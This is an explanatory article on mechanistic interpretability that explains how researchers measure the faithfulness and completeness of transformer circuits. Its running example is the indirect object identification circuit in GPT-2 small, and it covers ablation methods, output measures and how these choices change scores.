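# Faithfulness and Completeness of Circuit Explanations in Neural Networks

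## Circuits in language models and the two questions asked of them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's weights automatically, so the people who build a language model can inspect every weight and still not know how the model completes a given sentence. One common form of explanation is a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. A circuit might explain how a model picks the right name to end a sentence, or how it chooses a later year than the one in its input.

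Researchers ask whether a circuit reproduces what the full model does (faithfulness) and whether it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour (completeness). A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A final step turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

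Between the input and the logits, the model keeps one running vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token and its place in the text. Each layer then changes the vectors in two ways. Its attention heads, which work in parallel, move information between positions. Each head "attends" to earlier positions by giving each one a weight, and passes on a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The layer's MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information at each position separately. Both heads and MLPs read the running vector, compute something from it and add the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate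 through it.

The additions are simple to write down. If $x_0$ is the embedding, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $i$ add, then after $L$ layers the residual stream holds

$$x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + \dots + (a_L + m_L).$$

Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of this sum. An early head's output therefore stays available to every later component unless something cancels it, and a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly.

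Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computational graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node to another wherever the first node's output can enter the second's input. The graph has no loops, starts at the embeddings and ends at the logits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The circuit they found is the running example below.

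Researchers choose what counts as a node. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note that the first circuits connected features, which are human-interpretable properties encoded in a network's activations, and that later studies of transformers extended the term "circuit" to connections between whole components. The choice of node greatly affects the scale of the problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined models with up to about four billion parameters. These models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, but between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons. Circuits also differ in what they are meant to explain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish circuits for a task, which researchers find by averaging over a set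 of prompts, from circuits for a single prompt.

### Ablation

A proposed subgraph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by running the model with some components disabled, a procedure called ablation. They cannot remove a component outright, because later parts of the network take its output vector as input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to replace that output with another vector.

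Three replacements are common. Suppose a head carries the name Mary to the final position on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts, which may still indicate that a name comes next but no longer indicates which one. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different prompt, such as one about Anna and Paul, so later components receive a specific but wrong name.

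Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Later components may depend on a head's average output, which zero ablation removes along with the information that varies between prompts. They used mean ablation instead, which removes whatever varies across a set of reference prompts and keeps whatever the prompts have in common. The result therefore depends on which reference prompts are chosen. Averaging over ordinary prompts like the one above would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is a large part of the solution, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. There is still no single convention. Li and Subramani, for example, use zero ablation for their main results and repeat them with mean ablation.

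Researchers also choose how much to replace. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) distinguishes replacing a component's whole output from replacing only what travels along a single edge. Replacing a single edge is finer-grained, since a head may send useful information to one later head but not to another.

Ablation lets researchers run a circuit without the rest of the model. $M(x)$ denotes the full model's logits on prompt $x$, and $C(x)$ denotes the logits when researchers ablate every node outside the circuit $C$. Every faithfulness score is based on comparing the two. The removal test does the opposite, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on something in the circuit.

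### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and 124 million parameters, performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should complete the prompt about the store with "Mary", who receives the drink, rather than "John", who gives it. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's, was 3.56.

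A person could solve the task with a short procedure, and this is the procedure that Wang and colleagues ascribe to the circuit:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the published account |
|---|---|---|
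| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about a name onto the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before and write where |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Bring that signal to the end of the prompt and turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
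| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which makes the prediction less confident |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the Name Movers |

They found the heads by working backwards from the logits. At each step they replaced what one head sends along a chosen route with its value from a prompt with other names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. This identified three heads near the end of the model that directly raise the score of the right name. They then looked for the earlier heads that determine where those three attend, and repeated the process towards the input.

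Wang and colleagues also tested what information the heads pass to one another. The S-Inhibition heads appear to send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. When the output of these heads was replaced with output from altered prompts in which both signals pointed to the wrong person, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary. Reversing only the position signal gave −0.99, while scrambling only the identity of the name gave 2.45, so position matters more than identity. Evidence of this kind is more specific than a score for the whole circuit because it ties particular heads to particular information.

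"Interpretability in the Wild" lists several gaps in its account. It cannot explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do. Its experiments left every MLP running, but the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. The circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference but fails the hardest test of completeness.

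The IOI circuit is an early result from a model that is tiny by current standards. Recent work covers considerably larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes how three models of three to four billion parameters learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt, and assigns about ninety heads to a single role. The IOI circuit nevertheless remains a standard test case, largely because so many of its parts have names and proposed functions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a version with 963 edges as a reference for examining how well faithfulness scores rank competing circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tests whether an AI research agent can arrive at the published descriptions of 18 heads in the circuit.

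### Three claims about one circuit

An engineer wants to know how a rooftop water tank fills each morning. She follows the pipes to a pump in the basement and describes it accurately. To check her work, she switches off everything else in the building and runs the pump, and the tank fills. She has not noticed a second pump elsewhere in the building that also feeds the tank. Her description contains no errors and her test gave the right result, but she would be wrong to say she knows how the tank fills.

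Saying that a circuit explains a behaviour can mean that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, that it computes the answer the way the model does, or that the model uses nothing else to produce the behaviour.

Running the circuit alone helps test the first claim, but what counts as "enough" depends on the experiment. With all other heads ablated, the 26 heads recover most of the logit difference, but so does a simpler circuit of 13 of them that Wang and colleagues use as a baseline. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) instead moves the outputs of selected heads from one prompt into another, and by that measure three of the four S-Inhibition heads are sufficient in the same model. This smaller number is consistent with the other two because the rest of the network still processes the three heads' outputs in that experiment.

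Researchers use the word "faithfulness" in different ways. Wang and colleagues use it only for the first claim, how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Other researchers, as the survey by Barez and colleagues notes, call a circuit faithful only if it also passes the removal test. In a separate literature, the word describes a model's written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the steps a model writes out before its answer reflect how it arrived at that answer, a question on which a circuit's score provides no evidence.

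The second claim is about how the model gets from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. They define explanatory faithfulness by comparing the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer with the model's actual activations. The engineer would fail this test if she drew a piston pump but the basement had a centrifugal one, even if her drawing predicted the water level accurately.

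A circuit can go wrong here in at least two ways. First, the descriptions of its parts may be inaccurate. Haklay and colleagues checked a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. Over 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Second, the parts may behave differently during testing. Geng and colleagues point out that when researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive inputs unlike those in the intact model, and their outputs change as a result. A good score may then partly reflect how well the circuit works with the replaced signals.

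The second pump is a problem for the third claim. Running the circuit alone cannot reveal the second pump, because that experiment begins by switching it off. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits can replicate the behaviour of one network. If two circuits can each replicate the behaviour, the success of one cannot show that the model relies only on that circuit. Components outside the circuit may also do work that typical prompts do not require, such as handling unusual cases.

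Naming the entire model as the circuit satisfies all three claims, because the model reproduces the behaviour perfectly and leaves nothing out. But doing so explains nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore also require minimality, which means that every component in the circuit should matter to the behaviour. Keeping circuits small works against completeness, because components that contribute only a little, or only sometimes, are the easiest to drop.

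Which claim a researcher needs depends on the use. The first two may be enough to show that a network can carry out some algorithm with a handful of heads. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by ablating its circuit also needs the third, because components outside the circuit could still produce the behaviour.

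## How a faithfulness score is calculated from the logit difference

The IOI circuit's score of 87% comes from running GPT-2 small twice on each prompt. Wang and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Run the full model and record the logit difference.
2. Mean-ablate every attention head outside the circuit, run the model on the same prompt and record the logit difference again.
3. Average each set of differences over the prompts. Call the full model's average $F(M)$ and the circuit's average $F(C)$.
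4. Take the size of the gap, $|F(M) - F(C)|$.

A gap of 0 means that, on average, the circuit favors the right name as strongly as the full model does. The average logit difference is 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit of 26 heads, so the gap is 0.46 and the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Dividing by 3.56 treats a logit difference of zero as no performance at all. But a model with everything ablated may still lean towards one answer, so many later studies measure that lean and subtract it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) defines the score as

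$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the chosen output measure and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. The full model scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply the same normalisation to circuits made of edges. They pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. Suppose component $u$ sends $z_u$ during the test run and $z'_u$ on the corrupted prompt. Component $v$ then receives

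$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\right],$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model. With none, it is the model reading the corrupted prompt, so $m(\emptyset)$ is just the model's average logit difference on corrupted prompts.

The subtraction hardly matters on IOI. Hanna and colleagues corrupt a prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is therefore only 0.03 on their corrupted prompts, compared with 3.80 on their normal ones.

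The corrupted baseline matters a great deal on another of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, which measures gender bias. The model reads "The nurse said that" and tends to continue with "she" rather than "he". The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", which reverses the preference. The logit difference averages 0.88 on the original prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones, a gap of 4.10. A circuit with no preference between the pronouns has a logit difference of 0, so it would score 3.22/4.10, or 79%. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that score at least 85%, and a circuit could reach that with a logit difference of 0.27, less than a third of the full model's. The score measures how much of the change between "man" and "nurse" the circuit reproduces. That is a sensible thing to measure, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of the model's preference that the circuit reproduces.

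Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A score above 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when ablation removes components that suppress that answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 1.486 for IOI circuits from Edge Pruning, which uses training to decide which edges to keep. That score is as far from a perfect match, which is 1, as 0.514 would be. A score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than the empty circuit, which on IOI amounts to favoring John.

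The absolute gap counts an overshoot and a shortfall equally. A search that only tries to keep the logit difference high favors overshoots, because it gains by dropping components that work against the right answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search method ACDC, lists this among the limitations of the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues therefore rank edges by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign.

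### What the logit difference leaves out

A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary. The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})} = e^{\,\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}}.$$

On a prompt where the logit difference is 3.56, Mary is $e^{3.56}$, or about 35, times as likely as John. The logit difference determines only this ratio. If the model assigned almost no probability to every other token, Mary would have about 97%. If it put most of its probability on "the" or "her", Mary could have 1% and John 0.03%, and the logit difference would still be 3.56. Wang and colleagues also measured the probability itself and found that GPT-2 small assigned the right name 49% on average, so the score largely doesn't measure about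 half of the model's prediction.

The logit difference doesn't change when both logits rise or fall by the same amount. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that it is therefore insensitive to components that raise the logits of both names. Suppose that some heads outside the circuit detect that a person's name should come next, and that ablating them lowers the logits of Mary and John by 5 each. Mary's probability would drop from 49% to below 1%. The circuit would rarely complete the sentence with either name, but it would still score 100%.

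Researchers often want this insensitivity. The IOI study examines how the model chooses between two names, and the logit difference leaves out how the model predicts that a name comes next. The measure is also convenient because it is approximately a sum of contributions from individual components, so a researcher can see which heads raise Mary's logit relative to the other name's and which lower it.

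The score measures only the choice between the two names, not the model's whole prediction for the sentence. A score of 87% on IOI does not mean that the circuit gives Mary 87% of the probability that the full model gives her. It also does not show whether the circuit ranks a third name above both.

### What averaging hides

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both pairs average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the circuit scores 50% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, and those scores average 175%.

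The two calculations disagree because they weight the prompts differently. If $m_i$ and $c_i$ are the model's and the circuit's logit differences on prompt $i$, then

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \cdot \frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

The ratio of averages is thus a weighted average of the per-prompt scores, with weights proportional to the full model's logit differences. In the example, the weights are 80% and 20%. Averaging the scores directly gives every prompt the same weight, including prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

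Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recalculated the IOI score both ways and found that averaging the per-prompt ratios gave a substantially higher figure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses a ratio of averages, while *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models read ambiguous sentences, averages the ratios. The 2024 study's scores for the small model Pythia-70M were either far above or far below 1, and two circuits in the larger Gemma-2-2B scored 0.07 and 0.23. Because papers average differently, their faithfulness scores are not always comparable.

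Scores also vary widely between prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* scored the IOI circuit on individual prompts and found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, while a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such a circuit matches the model on average partly because scores that are too high on some prompts offset scores that are too low on others. The paper recommends reporting the worst case along with the average.

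Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of the extreme scores are harmless. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%, although the two outputs are close. They tested this explanation on several tasks. In their main example, GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so no circuit had to be a compromise between prompts, but the scores still varied widely. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a score 0.27 away from perfect, while a larger circuit's score was about 80 away.

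The worst scores came from prompts on which the full model had almost no preference. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to grow with the strength of the model's preference, so the extreme scores came from the division. Wu and colleagues also found that when the preference is weak, importance is spread over more edges, and a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. They conclude that a score for a whole task should penalize a circuit less for doing poorly on such prompts. The ratio of averages already does this because it gives them little weight.

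This explains the outliers better than the broad middle of the distribution, since GPT-2 small has a clear preference on most IOI prompts. Zhang and colleagues also found failures on individual prompts with a test that involves no division. They checked whether circuits choose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.956 on the normalised logit difference and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on about 85% of the prompts the model got wrong.

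This barely affects an average over all prompts, because the model makes errors on less than 1% of them. The small effect can also be in the wrong direction. On a prompt where the model wrongly prefers John, a circuit that prefers Mary adds a positive number to its total, while the model adds a negative one. Correcting the model's mistakes therefore raises the score of a circuit that is below 100%, although a faithful circuit would repeat them.

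### Other ways to compare the outputs

The main alternatives are KL divergence, probability difference and accuracy. KL divergence compares the full model's probabilities $p_M$ with the circuit's probabilities $p_C$ over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t) \log \frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}.$$

The divergence between the two distributions is 0 when they are identical and positive otherwise. The probability difference is the probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Accuracy measures how often the circuit ranks the right answer first.

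The measures can give the same circuit very different scores. The following three examples show how a circuit's output might differ from the full model's on a prompt where the model assigns a probability of 49% to "Mary", 1.4% to "John", 30% to "the" and 5% to "a".

| Change in the circuit's output | Logit difference, as a share of the model's | Probability of Mary | Probability difference | KL divergence | Mary above John? |
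|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 49% | 48 points | 0 | Yes |
| Both names' logits fall by 5 | 100% | 0.7% | 0.6 points | 1.8 | Yes |
| Only John's logit falls, by 2.3 | 165% | 50% | 49 points | 0.02 | Yes |
| "the" and "a" swap probabilities | 100% | 49% | 48 points | 0.45 | Yes |

Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence detects the collapse in both names' probabilities. It suits any task because it needs no designated wrong answer, and Hanna and colleagues note that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends it for this reason. It also counts every difference from the model's output as an error, even an improvement.

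But KL divergence can also be less sensitive than the logit difference. It weights each token by the probability that the full model gives it, which for John is only 1.4%. Lowering John's logit much further therefore hardly affects the KL divergence, though it raises the logit difference to 165%. In the last row, KL divergence penalises the circuit for confusing "the" with "a". That penalty is appropriate if the circuit is meant to explain the whole prediction, but not if it is meant to explain only the choice of name.

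KL divergence is also an average, and circuits chosen by minimising it can still fail to reproduce most of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested IOI circuits that automated methods had found by minimising KL divergence from the full model. Under mean ablation, these circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors, and the best of them had 6,498 edges, about a fifth of the total. When they reran ACDC and gave the errors half the total weight, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

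Rounding can also distort the KL divergence. A softmax never gives a token zero probability in theory, but a computer can round a very small probability down to zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Wu and colleagues ran into this with Pythia-160M and reported logit and probability differences instead. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examined the scores a search gives to single edges, and most of these scores are tiny. For IOI on GPT-2 small, at standard 32-bit precision, 19.3% of 32,477 edge scores were negative or off by more than a tenth. The 1,000 highest-scoring edges were still the right ones, so errors at this precision matter little to a search that keeps only the top edges. At one of the 16-bit precisions, about 15% of the top 1,000 were wrong.

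Probability difference is useful when a task has many right answers. In the greater-than task, the model is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with any number above 41. Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the valid endings and subtract those of the invalid ones. Summing logits this way would not be meaningful, because logits have no common scale.

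Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which can hide large changes inside the network. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a token goes from 99% to 99.9999%. Its probability rises by less than one percentage point, but its logit has to rise by 9.22. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can overlook components that work against the right answer. The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. In the paper's experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, more of the effect appeared at the last token of the subject's name when measured by probability than by logit difference.

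Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret. It is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit chooses the right answer, so no single prompt can distort it. But it ignores the margin, so a circuit that favors Mary by a logit difference of 0.01 on every prompt gets the same accuracy as one that favors her by 4. Researchers also have to decide whether to take the right answers from the task or from the full model. A circuit that corrects the model's mistakes scores higher if they use the task's answers, but not if they use the model's.

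Geng and colleagues tested how often these differences affect the choice between circuits. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scoring each circuit by KL divergence on one set of prompts and measuring how often it matched the model's answer on another. Among circuits from four automated methods, the circuit with the better KL score matched the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They also found such reversals with the logit difference and the probability difference. Some are expected, because a small change can flip the answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a large change elsewhere can leave it the same. They attribute others to the ablation itself.

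Each measure misses something different, so reporting several is more informative than choosing one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses KL divergence as its faithfulness score and also reports accuracy and the average probability of the correct token.

### How the measure affects which circuit a search finds

Automated methods use an output measure to decide which edges to keep, so the choice of measure affects the circuit itself as well as its score. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Edge Pruning, which normally minimises KL divergence from the full model. They ran it from several random starting points, then repeated the runs with a cross-entropy loss that measures only task performance. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either circuit. They did this for IOI and for Docstring,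 a task in which the model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Task | Loss | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average number of edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task-specific | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task-specific | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

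With the task-specific loss, the two most different IOI circuits shared only 6% of their edges, although the circuits were smaller and more accurate on average than the KL circuits. The larger size of the KL circuits does not explain their greater overlap, because two random sets of 500 edges, out of roughly 32,000, would share about eight.

Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the full vocabulary makes the search keep edges that preserve the model's output in general, rather than edges that perform the task. If so, the consistency of the KL circuits is weaker evidence than it seems. Different runs may find the same edges for separating "the" from "a" but different edges for choosing between Mary and John. More circuits can achieve a low loss when the loss depends only on the answer, and the starting point determines which one the search finds. The experiment used cross-entropy, so it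 does not show exactly how a search based on the logit difference would behave, but the logit difference also constrains very little of the output.

KL divergence does not guarantee a better circuit either. Hanna and colleagues used it to search for circuits that name the category of an object, as in "diamonds, and other gems". They found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits built by directly measuring each edge's effect scored lower. They warn that the KL search may have reached full faithfulness by missing important heads that work against the right answer.

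### Computation that leaves the output unchanged

All of these measures compare the model's output with the circuit's. KL divergence measures more of the output than the logit difference does, so it can detect changes that the logit difference cannot. But with any output measure, adding a component to the circuit doesn't change the score if the measured output stays the same on every prompt.

Components outside the circuit can do substantial work that the score misses. Suppose that one head outside the circuit raises Mary's logit by 1.5 and another lowers it by 1.5. Ablating both leaves every logit unchanged, so the circuit scores 100% on the logit difference and 0 on KL divergence, although the full model uses both heads on every prompt. A component may also prepare information for a later word. Studies usually measure the output only at the position where the next token is the answer, so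 the score doesn't reflect work that affects only the text after Mary's name. It can also miss components that respond to features the test prompts never vary.

Leaving out half the heads in the IOI circuit does not worsen its faithfulness score. The 13-head baseline omits both Negative Name Movers, all eight Backup Name Movers and three other heads. Wang and colleagues report that its average logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. The smaller circuit is therefore slightly more faithful by this measure, even though it omits the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit difference on ordinary prompts when nothing is ablated.

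## How replacing the rest of the model changes the score

The IOI circuit's 87% score depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model and how they compared the outputs. Other replacements that seem just as reasonable as their mean ablation give the same 26-head circuit very different scores, some above 100% or below 0%.

### The six choices in an ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* breaks an ablation down into six choices.

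| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity (the units in the graph) | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component type (what to replace) | A node's whole output, a single edge, a branch | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones | Specific positions |
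| Direction | Corrupt a normal run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a normal run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The paper compares seven earlier circuit studies, and no two of them made the same six choices.

A branch is one complete path through the model, for example from the embeddings through a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 9 to the logits. Ablating single branches isolates their effects most precisely, but is often impractical because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers.

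Researchers also use two replacement values besides the zero, mean and resample ablations described earlier. The first is the activation that results from adding random noise to the prompt's embeddings. The second, which Li and Subramani list as optimal ablation, is the constant that gives the model the lowest loss when it replaces a component's output.

The result expected of a good circuit depends on which components are patched and whether they are noised or denoised. Noising puts corrupted activations into a normal run. Noising everything outside the circuit should leave the behaviour intact, which is the usual faithfulness test. Noising the circuit itself should destroy the behaviour, which is the removal test. Denoising puts normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt. Restoring the circuit's activations should bring back the right answer, but restoring only those outside it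 should not.

Noising the rest of the model and denoising the circuit both give the circuit normal activations, but they are not equivalent. When researchers denoise the circuit, the rest of the model still runs, so information from the restored heads can reach the output through heads outside the circuit. A good denoising result can therefore depend partly on components that the circuit leaves out. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit blocks these routes through outside heads.

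### How the choices move published scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* rescored the IOI circuit using logit difference under several combinations of these choices. Wang and colleagues had specified which heads feed into which, but they tested the circuit by keeping or ablating whole heads. Ablating single edges instead raised the score substantially. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered it, although the drop was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated. Ablating at every token position rather than at specific ones also consistently lowered the score.

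Smaller details also affected the score. It was higher on prompts that begin with the repeated name ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on prompts that begin with the other name, and it rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template, and an average over so few prompts probably still contains information about particular names.

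The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges at the token positions they specified. The median score under that test was well over 100%, so the circuit as they described it favors the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. This suggests that their description omits connections that weaken the full model's preference for the right name.

The same paper found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. With edge ablation, the published Docstring circuit did significantly better under mean ablation than under resampling. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to chance, about one third. Resampling uses activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. These activations favor a specific wrong answer, and resampling the whole model reduces its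 accuracy to 0%. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling but did far better under mean ablation. The researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to find where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have the full mechanism, so this result does not refute them. It does show that a test can be much harder when the replacement activations favor a wrong answer than when they favor no answer.

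### What the ablation counts as part of the task

A tiny transformer called X-Proportion shows why no single ablation gives the correct circuit. A compiler called Tracr translated a short program into the model's weights, without any training, so researchers know exactly how the model works. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

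The first MLP marks every "x". An attention head in the second layer then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. This requires each character's position, which the head gets through a direct edge from the input. The edge also carries the characters themselves, but the head uses only the positions.

Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the replacement value:

- Resample ablation replaces the edge's signal with the signal from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x. The characters change, but the third position is still the third position. The head receives everything it needs, the output stays the same, and the edge appears unnecessary.
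- Zero ablation erases the positions along with the characters. The head can no longer average over the right positions, so the circuit has to include the edge.

Both circuits are correct, but only one treats working out the positions as part of the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* states, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Mean ablation raises the same issue for IOI. If the averages come from IOI-like prompts, they preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to include whatever makes the model produce a name.

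The X-Proportion example also led to a correction of an earlier comparison of search methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had tested ACDC and two other methods on this model, and none fully recovered the reference circuit. This was largely because the reference circuit was defined by zero ablation, while all three methods search with resampling or an approximation of it. When the reference was instead the circuit that resampling requires, and all three methods worked on edges, they all recovered it perfectly.

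Changing which prompts the mean is taken over has a similar effect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models in which most weights are zero, to make their circuits easier to read. It replaces ablated activations with their mean over general training text rather than over the task's prompts. This removes much of the information that the task's prompts share, so the circuit has to supply more of it. The paper reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching, which replaces activations with values from another prompt.

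### Keeping whole components or single edges

Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, and A also feeds 200 other components. Edge-level scoring lets A's normal signal reach B and replaces what A sends to the other 200. Source-level scoring lets A's normal signal through everywhere, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. If $E$ is the set of all edges in the model and $V_C$ is the set of nodes from which at least one circuit edge starts, source-level scoring in effect tests the larger circuit

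$$\{(u,v) \in E : u \in V_C\}.$$

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the difference on a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The study ran ACDC on five Pythia models with five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed control, with three runs for each. For each model, it then took the edges ACDC selected for all five sets. In Pythia-1.4b, these shared edges had an accuracy of only 12% under edge-level scoring and about 97% under source-level scoring, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 22 points.

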